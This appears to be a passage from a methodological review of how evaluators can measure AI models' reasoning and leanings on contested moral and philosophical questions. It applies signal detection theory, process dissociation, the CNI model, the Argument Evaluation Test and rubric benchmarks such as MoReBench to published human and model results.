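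- Sensitivity: d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)
- Criterion: c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.9) is 1.28. A higher d′ means the respondent tells valid arguments from invalid ones more reliably. A negative c means the respondent is inclined to say "valid", and a positive c means the respondent is reluctant to.

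This design suits contested questions because people who disagree about a conclusion can still agree on whether an argument for it is valid. An evaluator could write these four arguments about Newcomb's problem, and many others like them:

| | For one box | For both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | Rational people pick the option with the best news value. That option is taking one box. So rational people take one box. | Rational people pick the option with the best causal effect. That option is taking both boxes. So rational people take both. |
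| Invalid | Rational people end up rich. People who take one box end up rich. So rational people take one box. | Rational people ignore what they cannot change. People who take both boxes ignore what they cannot change. So rational people take both. |

Suppose a model accepts 90% of the valid arguments for taking one box and 50% of the invalid ones. For taking both boxes, it accepts 74% of the valid arguments and 26% of the invalid ones. The model distinguishes valid from invalid arguments about equally well on either side, with a d′ of 1.28 for one-boxing and 1.29 for two-boxing. Only the criterion differs, at −0.64 for one-boxing and 0 for two-boxing, which means the model accepts arguments for one-boxing more readily. Subtracting the acceptance rates instead gives 40 points for one-boxing and 48 for two-boxing, which wrongly suggests that the model reasons worse about one-boxing.

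In 2010, Dube, Rotello and Heit argued that belief bias in people works in the same way. They asked people how confident they were in each judgment, to trace how hits and false alarms rose together as the standard for saying "valid" became looser. Difference scores are correct only if this relationship is a straight line, but it was curved. The results for believable and unbelievable conclusions lay on the same curve, which implies equal sensitivity. Rotello and Heit (2014), in *The neural correlates of belief bias*, give rates from one of the experiments. People accepted 86% of valid and 61% of invalid arguments with believable conclusions, and 68% and 32% of those with unbelievable ones. The differences between valid and invalid arguments are 25 and 36 points, but d′ is about 0.80 and 0.94, while c is −0.68 for believable conclusions and 0 for unbelievable ones.

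The 1983 rates fit this account less well, because they still imply a d′ of 0 for believable conclusions and 1.30 for unbelievable ones. Trippas and colleagues provide better evidence in a meta-analysis of 22 studies and 993 people that allowed for differences between people and between arguments. They found no general effect of believability on sensitivity, but they did find an effect that depended on a person's reasoning ability. They also found that researchers can usually estimate d′ without confidence ratings, which makes the method practical for models that only answer "valid" or "invalid".

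Two other results show how much the conclusion depends on the task. In *Using forced choice to test belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, people saw two arguments and judged which was valid, so a general readiness to say "valid" could not favor either one. Belief bias disappeared, but when people could view only one set of premises at a time, they judged unbelievable conclusions more accurately. *Modeling causal conditional reasoning data using SDT* reports that "if–then" arguments produced a straight line instead of a curve. For such arguments, a leaning could show up in d′ as a difference in skill.

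### Belief bias in language models

*Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) provided early evidence that language models share this bias. A later version covers models such as Chinchilla, PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5. Both the models and the people in the study tended to call an argument valid when its conclusion was believable, whether or not it was valid. When the arguments used made-up words, both leaned slightly toward "valid", which gives a baseline for their tendency to accept arguments regardless of content.

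Newer models differ widely. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) tested 14 models and compared accuracy on congruent items, where logic and belief favour the same answer, with accuracy on incongruent ones:

| Model | Congruent | Incongruent | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 62.0% | 41.2% | 20.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.0% | 35.2% | 46.9 |
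| Llama 3.3 70B | 85.3% | 53.6% | 31.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100.0% | 98.6% | 1.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.2% | 98.4% | 0.8 |

The gap looks like a loss of reasoning ability, but Rotello and Heit show with simple algebra that it measures something else. Accuracy on congruent items is the average of the hit rate for believable conclusions and the rate of correct rejections for unbelievable ones. Accuracy on incongruent items combines the other two rates. If each group has as many valid arguments as invalid ones, subtracting the second average from the first leaves:

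gap = rate of "valid" for believable conclusions − rate of "valid" for unbelievable conclusions

On a balanced test, Llama 3.2 3B called believable arguments valid about 47 percentage points more often than unbelievable ones. Its average accuracy over both groups, which is a better guide to skill, was only about 59%. The even smaller Llama 3.2 1B had a narrower gap, but its average accuracy was about 52%, so it may have been guessing too often for a leaning to show.

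High skill can also hide a leaning. Suppose two models both have a criterion of −0.5 for believable conclusions and 0.5 for unbelievable ones, but one has a sensitivity of 1 and the other a sensitivity of 4. The gap is 34 points for the first model and only 6 for the second, because the second finds few arguments uncertain enough for the criterion to matter. The tiny gaps of the best models therefore do not show that belief has stopped influencing them. To find out, an evaluator would have to give them arguments hard enough to cause mistakes.

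### The criterion belongs to the model and the prompt

In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) tested whether c is a fixed trait of a model, using a different judgment. He asked six small open base models and their post-trained versions whether German texts came from a person or an AI. In some prompts he told them that 20% of the texts were AI-generated, and in others that 80% were.

Raising the stated share moved the criterion toward answering "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons. In the other 24, the model gave nearly every text the same answer under both prompts, so the criterion could not move. The average shift across all 72 was 1.19, while sensitivity changed by only 0.14 and in no consistent direction. Reversing the order of the two answer options shifted the criterion by 0.78 on average. One base model, OLMo 2, called 89% of short chat messages AI-generated with one order and none of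 them with the other. Laubrock concludes that the criterion is a property of the model together with the prompt.

What a claim says also affects whether models accept it. *Logical forms complement probability in understanding language model (and human) performance* (2025) found that models tended to answer "yes" to claims in ordinary propositional logic but to reject claims that something is necessarily true. An evaluator who wants to measure a leaning toward one-boxing should therefore compare criteria for the one-boxing and two-boxing conclusions under the same prompt and with arguments of the same logical form, so that any habit affecting both equally cancels out.

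Laubrock also shows how to measure sensitivity when a model keeps giving the same answer. In 23 of 36 conditions, more than 95% of the texts got the same answer. The study used the probabilities that the model assigned to the two possible answers to check whether the preference for "AI" was stronger for AI texts than for human texts. Sometimes it was weaker. The post-trained Gemma 3 12B had a sensitivity of −0.81 on the chat messages, which a shifted criterion cannot explain.

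A model's answers can show low sensitivity even when the model has the relevant information. Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activations separated the same messages fairly well, with a median d′ of 1.35. A classifier that used only word frequencies did better, at 1.73, so the activations needn't contain any sophisticated understanding of authorship. But they did contain information that the models weren't using in their answers, so a test based on answers alone can underestimate what a model could do.

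### Process dissociation

Validity doesn't help with a moral dilemma in which both options are defensible. A respondent who refuses to sacrifice one person to save five might have a strong aversion to causing harm or a weak concern for outcomes. Huang's stance scale has the same ambiguity. *Deontological and utilitarian inclinations in moral decision making* (Conway and Gawronski, 2013) addressed this ambiguity in moral dilemmas with process dissociation, a technique from memory research.

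Ludwig, Reisenzein and Hiemisch (2020), in *Effects of Instrumentality and Personal Force on Deontological and Utilitarian Inclinations*, explain the method with the example of a driver about to hit a mother and child. In the incongruent version, the driver can avoid them only by swerving into an old woman. Concern for outcomes favours swerving, but the rule against causing harm forbids it. In the congruent version, swerving would hit a group of children, so both considerations count against it.

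The method assumes that concern for outcomes decides the answer with probability U. If it doesn't, the aversion to causing harm decides with probability D. If neither decides, the respondent accepts the harmful action. This gives two rejection rates:

- Congruent: U + (1 − U) × D
- Incongruent: (1 − U) × D

Suppose a respondent rejects the harm in 90% of congruent dilemmas and 60% of incongruent ones. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives U = 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, and the second equation then gives D = 0.6 / (1 − 0.3) ≈ 0.86. If another respondent rejects the harm in 70% of congruent dilemmas and 60% of incongruent ones, U = 0.1 and D ≈ 0.67. A conventional test, which uses only incongruent dilemmas, would score both respondents as 40% utilitarian, even though the first has more of both inclinations.

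U and D seem to measure different things in people. Conway and Gawronski found that keeping people's minds busy with another task lowered U but not D, while encouraging empathy raised D but not U. Ludwig and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 40 studies in which the average correlation between U and D was only 0.10.

Conversations with AI can also change D and U separately. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026), 124 people discussed 20 dilemmas with a version of GPT-4o that argued either from moral rules or from outcomes. The rule-based version raised people's D and the outcome-based version raised their U, and neither significantly changed the other score. Both effects were still present two weeks later.

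U and D measure inclinations rather than skill, but poor comprehension can distort both. Suppose a model with the first respondent's views understands only half the dilemmas and guesses evenly on the rest. Its rejection rates would be 70% and 55%, so U would fall from 0.3 to 0.15 and D from 0.86 to 0.65. The model would look less concerned about outcomes because it had misread half the questions. A model that answers "no" to everything would have U = 0 and D = 1, the profile of a perfect rule-follower. Process dissociation therefore needs comprehension checks and crossed question forms as much as any other test of stance.

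The labels can also reflect the evaluator's own moral view. In *Foreign and Regional Languages Make You Less Deontological*, one dilemma labelled congruent concerned an abortion to avoid a social and economic burden. Both inclinations were supposed to count against it, but 78.5% of participants judged it appropriate, and the researchers dropped the item. Had they kept it, those participants would have appeared less concerned about outcomes only because they disagreed with the test's makers about abortion.

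### Adding a preference for inaction

In the dilemmas above, the rule always forbids acting, so a respondent who simply prefers to do nothing looks like someone who follows rules. The CNI model adds dilemmas in which a norm requires action, such as saving a life. It has three parameters: sensitivity to consequences (C), sensitivity to norms (N) and a general preference for inaction (I). Consequences decide the answer with probability C. If they don't, norms decide with probability N. If neither decides, the respondent does nothing with probability I and otherwise acts.

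Let q = (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I), the probability that a respondent acts when neither consequences nor norms have decided. The probabilities of acting are then:

| | Benefits exceed costs | Costs exceed benefits |
|---|---|---|
| A norm forbids acting | C + q | q |
| A norm requires acting | C + (1 − C)N + q | (1 − C)N + q |

With C = 0.2, N = 0.3 and I = 0.5, the respondent acts in 48% and 28% of the dilemmas in the top row and in 72% and 52% of those in the bottom row. Process dissociation uses only the top row. It would give U = 0.2, which matches C, but D = 0.65, which combines the respondent's modest sensitivity to norms (N) with their tendency to do nothing (I).

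The extra parameter, I, can change how a result is interpreted. Gawronski, Conway and colleagues (2020), in *On the validity of the CNI model of moral decision-making*, report two experiments in which a distracting task raised I, from 0.47 to 0.52 and from 0.46 to 0.55, without significantly changing C or N. Under the earlier method, the effect of distraction had appeared as weaker concern for outcomes.

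People who score high on psychopathy tend to look more utilitarian in conventional dilemmas. In one of the CNI studies, their sensitivity to consequences (C) was 0.13, compared with 0.27 for people with low scores, and their sensitivity to moral norms (N) was 0.00, compared with 0.36. With the values for general preference for inaction (I) of 0.53 and 0.59, these estimates imply that high scorers would accept the harmful action in about 54% of conventional dilemmas and low scorers in about 46%. Judged by those dilemmas alone, the high scorers would seem to care more about the greater good, even though their answers depended less on it.

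Critics doubt that N measures how much people care about norms. In *Consequences, norms, and inaction*, Baron and Goodwin (2020) asked people which rules applied to some of the dilemmas, and many disagreed with the designers. In a second paper with that title, Baron and Goodwin (2021) add that the method needs many "perverse" responses, which go against both norms and consequences when the two agree. Such responses may come from ambiguous dilemmas. If so, people who score high on psychopathy might differ in how they read the dilemmas rather than in how much they care about norms.

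Gawronski and colleagues reply that the model requires answers to change with norms and consequences, and that many perverse responses would make it fit badly. It fitted the data in 21 of their 23 published studies. This is weaker support than it sounds, because the model uses three parameters to explain four rates. The only thing left to test is whether the effect of consequences is the same size in both rows of the table, as it is in the example (20 points). A model could pass this test even if N reflected something other than norms. Gawronski and colleagues concede that one of their six basic dilemmas failed to capture norms as intended, and they recommend dropping it. They also accept that a preference for inaction can itself express a moral rule, "first, do no harm".

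Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) applied the CNI questionnaire to language models in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*. They had six models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3, judge dilemmas alone and after discussion with one or two copies of themselves. All six found directly harming one person for the benefit of others more acceptable in groups, as people do. An earlier study traced the shift in people to greater sensitivity to consequences, but Keshmirian and colleagues found that the groups of models showed either lower sensitivity to norms or more equal concern for strangers and familiar people. If the critics are right about ambiguous dilemmas, however, a lower N could also mean that discussion changed how the models interpreted the cases.

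### Rating arguments one disagrees with

A good reasoner can have both inclinations in a moral dilemma, and most arguments about contested questions are not simply valid or invalid. The Argument Evaluation Test, which Keith Stanovich and Richard West published in 1997, comes closer to what an evaluator of such questions needs. Respondents first rate how far they agree with statements about public issues. Later they read short exchanges in which a fictional character, Dale, defends one of these statements, a critic objects and Dale replies. They rate the strength of the reply, assuming its factual claims are true.

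In one exchange, Dale argues that welfare should be cut because recipients buy expensive food with their benefits. A critic answers that nearly all recipients buy only essentials, and Dale replies that many of them are lazy. Dale's reply is weak because it ignores the objection, and someone who wants to cut welfare should be able to see that.

Experts rate the same replies. For each respondent, the researchers then fit a regression, which finds the weights that best predict that person's ratings:

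rating = constant + a × expert-judged quality + b × prior agreement + error

The weight a measures how closely the ratings follow the quality of the arguments when agreement is held constant, and b measures how much agreement raises them when quality is held constant. Suppose two models have the same skill by this measure, with a = 0.6, but different leanings, with b = 0.1 for the first and 0.5 for the second. If both read a reply that is one unit better than average and supports a view they reject by one unit, the first rates it 0.5 above its own average rating and the second 0.1 above.

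Stanovich and West found that people with higher cognitive ability relied more on argument quality. Open-minded thinking also predicted this reliance with ability held constant. The weight a therefore reflects both skill and willingness to judge an opponent's argument fairly.

The experts' ratings are another weak point, because if the experts share a leaning, a model that also has it will seem to have good judgment. The set also has to contain strong and weak arguments on both sides. If all the good arguments about Newcomb's problem favoured two boxes, a committed two-boxer could match the experts without assessing any of the arguments, and the regression could not separate a from b. The test also has to be long enough. With the original test's 23 exchanges, each standardised weight has a standard error of about 0.2, which is too large to tell most individuals apart. This problem is easier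 to solve for language models than for people, because models can rate hundreds of arguments.

A positive b can be justified. Someone with good reasons for a view should be more suspicious of an argument against it, because the argument probably contains a mistake. The instruction to accept the factual claims removes part of this justification, but a respondent may still reasonably doubt that the claims support the conclusion. An evaluator can treat b as a measure of leaning without assuming that the ideal value is zero.

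An evaluator using the test on a model should ask for its stance and its ratings in separate conversations, because the model might otherwise adjust the ratings to fit the view it has just stated. Cooper and colleagues collected expert ratings of philosophical critiques, which could serve as the quality scores.

### The Moral Competence Test

The psychologist Georg Lind built a similar comparison into his Moral Competence Test, previously called the Moral Judgment Test. The test presents two dilemmas. In one, workers break into an office to find proof that their managers are spying on them. In the other, a doctor helps a terminally ill patient to die. Respondents say whether each decision was right, then rate six arguments for it and six against. Each set of six includes one argument for each of Kohlberg's stages of moral development.

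The C-score (unrelated to the C of the CNI model) is the percentage of the variation in a respondent's ratings that the stage of the arguments explains:

C = 100 × variation between stages / total variation

Both variations are sums of squared distances from the respondent's average rating. Here is a smaller, invented version with one strong and one weak argument on each side:

| Respondent | Strong, for | Weak, for | Strong, against | Weak, against | C |
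|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges only by quality | 3 | −3 | 3 | −3 | 100 |
| Judges only by side | 3 | 3 | −3 | −3 | 0 |
| Mild leaning | 3 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 50 |
| Strong leaning | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | 20 |
| Prefers weak arguments | −3 | 3 | −3 | 3 | 100 |

For the respondent with a mild leaning, the average rating is 1, and the four ratings differ from it by 2, 0, 0 and −2. The squares of these differences add up to 8. Strong arguments average 2 and weak ones average 0, so quality accounts for 4 of the 8, and C is 50.

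The respondent with a strong leaning also rates strong arguments 2 points above weak ones, but has a C of only 20. The leaning increases the total variation in ratings, so quality explains a smaller share of it. C therefore mixes response to quality with strength of leaning, which an evaluator wants to keep apart. Standardised regression weights have the same defect, because in a balanced design C is 100 times the square of the standardised weight for quality. Weights in the original rating points avoid it, since the weight for quality is 2 for both respondents.

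Another problem, shown in the last row of the table, is that someone who consistently favours the worst arguments gets full marks. This happens because C measures how consistently a respondent distinguishes between stages, whichever ones they prefer. Lind argues in its defence that people hardly ever do this, and that most prefer the higher stages in roughly the expected order. James Rest and colleagues argued in 1997 that preference for high-stage arguments, which their own Defining Issues Test measures, is a more valid indicator of moral development than consistency. But Lind's score has one clear advantage over theirs, because it requires respondents to recognise good arguments against their own opinion.

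Like the Defining Issues Test, Lind's test also relies on Kohlberg's stages as a measure of quality, so the same moral objection applies to it. The problem could be worse for language models. Kasat and colleagues suspect that they favour talk of rights and principles whatever the dilemma. If so, a model might give high ratings to every argument that mentions rights, on both sides, and get an excellent C-score without checking whether any of the arguments fits the case. Refusals could also be a problem, because the doctor's case is half of Lind's test and most of the models Tanmay and colleagues tested would not respond to a similar one.

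An evaluator could keep Lind's balanced layout but replace the stages with expert ratings of each argument's quality. Adding some arguments that use lofty moral language but are irrelevant to the dilemma would help detect a model that responds only to the vocabulary.

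## Can reasoning be graded without grading the conclusion?

People who disagree about a conclusion can often agree that a particular argument for it is weak. If they agree often enough, evaluators can grade reasoning about a contested question without first deciding the question. Cooper and colleagues built their dataset on this idea. It contains 951 critiques of 442 positions in subjects including decision theory, ethics, philosophy of mind and politics. Six experts contributed ratings, but Emery Cooper made 946 of the 1,458, so a model's score mostly measures how closely it agrees with one person.

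### Two critiques with the same conclusion

Raters give each critique several scores between 0 and 1. Centrality is how much the position depends on the claims under attack. Strength is how far the critique refutes those claims. Correctness is the share of the critique that is true, and clarity is how precisely a careful reader can tell what it means. Raters also give an overall score, which starts from centrality multiplied by strength. That product estimates how much the critique should lower the confidence of someone who had found the position convincing. For instance, a product of 0.25 would lower that person's confidence from 100% to 75%.

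The instructions are meant to keep a rater's own view of the conclusion out of the score. An appeal to authority is treated as having no strength, so saying that most philosophers reject dualism scores 0 as a critique of dualism. A critique that only expresses disagreement also scores low.

One position in the dataset is an attempt to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises, which many philosophers consider impossible. The premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. The conclusion is that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

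Two of the critiques accept that the conclusion follows but argue that one of the premises is not factual. One objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". This is a mistake, because the premise only reports what Dahlia believes, and it could be true even if she were wrong about Bertie. The other critique objects to the second premise. If all of Dahlia's beliefs are true, then whenever she believes that someone ought to do something, they ought to do it, and that is a moral claim. Three experts gave the mistaken critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05, and gave the other 0.95, 1 and 1.

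A grader who looked only at the conclusions would give the two critiques the same mark, since both conclude that the argument fails. Claude Opus 4 gave the mistaken critique 0.9 for strength, 1 for correctness and 0.9 overall. It correctly identified the first premise as describing a belief, but counted the premise as partly moral because the belief contains an "ought". Cooper and colleagues call this a fairly typical failure, in which a model reaches a wrong verdict without much thought. Worked examples led models to reason more thoroughly and avoid some of these mistakes.

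### How closely models agree with the experts

Cooper and colleagues score models with two penalties, called losses, so lower is better. The weighted ranking loss compares pairs of critiques of the same position. The penalty is zero if the model puts a pair in the same order as the human rater, the difference between the two human scores if it reverses the order, and half that difference if it gives a tie. Reversing two critiques that Cooper rated 0.45 and 0.43 gives a penalty of only 0.02, while reversing the two critiques of the Dahlia argument gives a penalty of 1. The final score averages these penalties over pairs and then over positions.

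Random ratings had a loss of 0.173. Since they get about half the comparisons wrong, a judge that reversed every pair would have a loss of about 0.35. GPT-5 had the lowest loss, 0.080, so it got about 23% of the comparisons wrong, weighted by the size of the difference.

The custom loss compares the scores themselves. It gives a weight of 0.5 to the overall score, 0.2 to the product of centrality and strength, 0.1 each to correctness and clarity, and the remaining 0.1 to two minor scores combined. (Very unclear critiques have a simpler formula.) For the mistaken critique, Opus 4's loss relative to Cooper's ratings was 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.73. Cooper's colleague Caspar Oesterheld differed from her only on correctness, by 0.2, so his loss was 0.02.

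| Judge | Weighted ranking loss | Custom loss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.080 | 0.211 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 | 0.222 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 0.103 | 0.290 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.115 | 0.319 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.118 | 0.375 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.152 | 0.312 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.173 | 0.433 |

Oesterheld's custom loss against Cooper's first ratings was 0.139 on the 209 critiques they both rated, while GPT-5's was 0.208. Two other experts had losses of 0.159 and 0.151 on the critiques they shared with Cooper, and GPT-5 again did worse, at 0.204 and 0.211. GPT-5, the best model of 2025, therefore agreed with Cooper less than her colleagues did, but the difference was small.

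The custom loss partly measures leniency. The average critique scores just over 0.3 overall, so a model that expects most critiques to be good will lose points on nearly all of them, even if it ranks them correctly. This probably explains why Gemini 2.5 Flash beats GPT-5 nano at ranking but has the worse custom loss. In signal detection theory, leniency resembles the criterion more than sensitivity, so the ranking loss is the better measure of skill.

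"Thinking" modes, in which a model reasons at length before it answers, made little difference. Opus 4.1's ranking loss improved from 0.090 to 0.086, while Claude Sonnet 4's worsened from 0.098 to 0.112, both within the margin of error. Cooper and colleagues suspect that developers train these modes mainly on mathematics and code, where they can check the answers, and that the benefit doesn't carry over to philosophy. But the prompt told every model to think step by step, so the comparison is between two kinds of reasoning and provides little evidence about whether reasoning helps at all.

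The models' ranking as judges of arguments roughly followed their general capability. Newer models usually beat older ones, and larger models usually beat smaller ones from the same company. This is what one would expect if judging arguments depends on the general capability factor, like most skills that benchmarks measure. Cooper and colleagues had worried that more capable models might be worse judges, because developers had trained them to please users or to avoid questioning widely accepted ideas.

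A capable model could also score well by recognising who wrote a critique, without following the argument. Model-written critiques in the dataset are disproportionately weak, and the long ones that the researchers wrote themselves are almost always strong. Cooper also checked her largest disagreements with the strongest AI raters, which may have pulled her ratings toward theirs. However, the researchers deliberately added critiques that the best AI judges disagreed on, which made the test harder for those models.

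### Raters who disagree about the conclusion

The method depends on experts being able to agree about an argument when they disagree about its conclusion. To test this, Cooper and colleagues randomly selected 52 critiques of 19 positions. Four experts rated all the critiques and two more rated some, without seeing one another's scores. The raters then talked for seven or eight hours. They were told to change a rating only because of a point about the argument, not just because others disagreed.

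On the critiques that all six experts rated, their first scores differed from the group's final average by 0.064 to 0.149 on the custom loss. After discussion, the range was 0.044 to 0.065. GPT-5 differed from the same average by 0.153, about as much as the most distant expert did before discussion. Many early disagreements came from different readings of a text or careless estimates of how much of it was true, and discussion resolved most of these.

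The raters agreed on the strength of one critique even though they disagreed about its conclusion. This is encouraging, but it is a single case. Four of the six raters also co-authored the dataset, and raters committed to opposing views might find it harder to agree.

Of the three large disagreements that remained after discussion, only one was about intuition. The position was that poverty does not reduce a person's freedom, because only interference by other people can do that. The critique was that if one person is born without legs and the government removes another's legs soon after birth, it would be strange to call only the second person unfree to walk. Raters' scores for the critique's strength ranged from 0.30 to 0.83. How strange the distinction seems depends on what one thinks freedom is, which is the question in dispute, so a rater can hardly score the critique without partly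 grading its conclusion.

Another lasting disagreement concerned a proposal to make every district's ethnic makeup match the country's, by relocating households if necessary. The critique was that people have a right to choose where they live. Overall scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.70 because the raters disagreed about whether anyone making the proposal would already have accounted for this objection. In the last of the three cases, raters found one another's readings of the text implausible.

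The method is weakest when a whole position rests on one contested claim. If a position assumes that one should take one box in Newcomb's problem, and a critique simply denies it, a rater has to take a side to judge the critique's strength. Cooper and colleagues found that such cases caused much less disagreement than differences of interpretation, but they accept that this might not hold for other raters.

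### Moral performance and moral competence

Most tests of moral reasoning in AI still grade the conclusion. In Snoswell and colleagues' survey of 69 papers, 75% compared models' judgments with a reference answer, and 48% asked for justifications. Only 15% assessed whether a judgment was reasonable without requiring it to match a particular answer.

In a 2026 paper in *Nature*, Haas and colleagues distinguish moral performance from moral competence. As the University of Alabama at Birmingham describes it, performance is producing morally appropriate outputs, while competence is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) calls the danger of performance without competence a "facsimile problem", in which a model imitates the form of moral reasoning but has no stable commitments behind it.

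Haas and colleagues recommend testing models on unfamiliar cases and changing one detail at a time. Lying to a spouse is usually wrong, but less so when the lie protects a surprise party, so a competent model should change its answer for that detail but not because the lie happens on a Tuesday. Evaluators should also vary the format, since earlier research found that models sometimes gave opposite answers to the same question in multiple-choice and open-ended form.

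Moral competence in this sense still requires morally appropriate outputs, so someone has to decide which outputs qualify. Haas and colleagues recognise that moral norms vary between cultures and suggest that evaluators may need separate tests for different cultures. An evaluator who wants to measure only the reasoning on a contested question has to go further and give full marks for good reasoning toward any defensible answer.

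*Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert, 2026) tried to grade reasoning without grading the conclusion, using nine models and 200 ambiguous dilemmas. Each model chose its own verdict and justified it. A judge model then identified the type of argument, such as an argument from consequences, and asked the standard questions for that type, such as how likely the consequences are. Two judge models scored the replies on whether the premises were acceptable, relevant and sufficient to support the conclusion.

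In 89.6% of cases, the two judges agreed on whether a defence had failed. About 18% of defences failed, and two judges that each failed that share at random would agree about 70% of the time. Scores were similar for different types of argument, which suggests that the method does not favour, say, appeals to consequences over appeals to values.

However, the scores partly measure willingness to commit. GPT-5.4 failed on 1% of its defences and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 55%. Claude mostly failed for giving too little support, and hardly ever for using false or irrelevant premises. Across all the models, the weakest defences used words of uncertainty, such as "might", about 50% more often than the others. A model that narrows its claim after a good question therefore loses marks, even if it was right to do so. Henselmans and colleagues acknowledge that their rubric cannot separate justified narrowing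 from unjustified narrowing. Narrowing is often justified on contested questions, so a low score could reflect good judgment, weak reasoning or a cautious disposition.

The study also shows that a good written defence does not prove moral competence in Haas and colleagues' sense, because the reasons a model gives to a reader may not be the ones that led to its verdict. For eight of the models, the researchers could compare the reasoning before the verdict with the later justification. Each of the eight used a different type of argument in the two texts on at least a fifth of the dilemmas.

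### Rubrics for moral dilemmas

*MoReBench* (2025) grades moral reasoning against lists of criteria. It has 1,000 scenarios, such as one in which an AI research agent could bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for the scenarios, and a second expert reviewed each list. Some criteria are for identifying a particular consideration, and others are for weighing considerations against one another or giving useful advice.

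Each criterion has a weight from −3 to 3, and a response satisfies a negative criterion by avoiding the fault it describes. The score is in effect the share of the total weight, ignoring minus signs, that a response satisfies. Suppose a list has three criteria with weights of 3, 2 and −3. A response that meets the first, misses the second and avoids the fault in the third earns 6 of the 8 points and scores 75%.

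Two experts who checked the same responses agreed well on which criteria each response met, with a kappa of 0.75, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. An AI judge, the open model GPT-oss-120b, then did the grading for the main results.

The researchers tested whether their criteria favour one side of a dilemma. For each of 30 cases, one group of experts wrote a high-quality piece of reasoning for a randomly assigned conclusion, and a second group wrote one for the opposite conclusion. The groups' average scores were 0.53 and 0.55, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.56). The researchers concluded that the criteria do not favour one line of reasoning over another.

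The test cannot support that claim, because it assigned the conclusions at random. If the criteria gave one side an unfair bonus of 0.2 in every case, the first group would argue for the favoured side in about half the cases and the second group in the other half, so the two averages would still be nearly equal. A better test would check, within each case, whether essays for opposite conclusions differ more in score than two equally good essays for the same conclusion do.

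About 8% of the criteria concern whether the advice is harmful or illegal, so they assess the conclusion directly and may bias the scores. In the medicine scenario, a criterion against breaking rules would lower the score of any argument for bending them, however good the reasoning. An evaluator could leave out such criteria when measuring competence and report them separately.

A companion set, MoReBench-Theory, avoids the problem by specifying which theory a model must use. It has 30 scenarios for each of five moral theories, and the experts wrote criteria for good reasoning within that theory. This resembles asking what causal decision theory recommends in Newcomb's problem. Models averaged 65.9% on Kant's duty-based ethics and 64.8% on Bentham's utilitarianism, but 58.0% on Aristotle's virtue ethics and 56.7% on Gauthier's contractarianism, which bases morality on agreements between self-interested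 people.

*MoReBench* describes these differences as partiality toward certain theories. They are better evidence of competence than of disposition, because the models were told which theory to use. The models may have been trained on more text about Kant and Bentham, as the paper also suggests, or the criteria for those theories may have been easier to meet. An evaluator would have to let a model choose a theory to find out which one it prefers.

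### Noticing what matters

A rubric can reward a model for mentioning the right considerations, but published dilemmas make those considerations easy to find because their writers leave out irrelevant details and use loaded words such as "steal" or "save". *Discerning What Matters*, by Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, examined whether models can still pick out what matters without this help.

The researchers asked six models and a group of laypeople to identify the morally relevant features of a scenario, weigh them, explain why they matter, reach a judgment and say what further information would help. About 590 other people then compared the responses in pairs and chose the better one for each task. In the first experiment, which used 12 published scenarios, four of the models were significantly better than laypeople at identifying relevant features, and none was significantly worse on any task.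 The published estimates imply that raters would prefer GPT-4o to the laypeople about 58% of the time on this task, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet about 53%.

The second experiment used 12 new scenarios with irrelevant details and less morally loaded language. Three models were now significantly worse than laypeople at identifying relevant features. Raters would prefer Claude 3.7 Sonnet an estimated 41% of the time, Gemini 1.5 Flash 45% and DeepSeek's chat model 47%. The other three models, including GPT-4o, did not differ significantly from laypeople. No model was significantly worse at explaining why features matter or at forming a judgment, so the weakness seems to be in noticing which features are relevant.

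The comparison favored the laypeople, because the researchers chose the best of several human responses to each scenario but used each model's first response. This makes the models' success in the first experiment more impressive and means their failure in the second is weaker evidence against them. The models also date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do better. The change in results between the experiments is still informative, since the researchers selected human responses the same way both times.

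In the second experiment, raters did not prefer professional philosophers' responses to those of laypeople on any task. Perhaps training in philosophy does not help people notice what matters in everyday situations. But the raters were also laypeople, and they may have missed qualities that philosophers value or preferred a familiar style. Kilov and colleagues acknowledge that style could have influenced the ratings of models as well. On average, 73% of raters agreed with the majority choice, only nine percentage points above what random choices would give with about nine raters per comparison.

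### Do mathematics and coding scores predict moral reasoning?

*MoReBench* compared 14 models' scores with their results on four other measures: AIME 2025 for mathematics, LiveCodeBench for programming, Humanity's Last Exam for difficult academic questions and Chatbot Arena for user preferences. The correlations were all between −0.245 and 0.216. By contrast, the *Safetywashing* study found that scores on the ETHICS benchmark correlated closely with general capability, and Cooper and colleagues found the same for skill at judging philosophical arguments.

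One interpretation is that moral reasoning is a separate skill that training in mathematics and code does not develop. *MoReBench* favours this view, citing Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did well in programming and mathematics competitions but satisfied only 27% of the criteria for logical moral reasoning, compared with an average of 48% across the 14 models.

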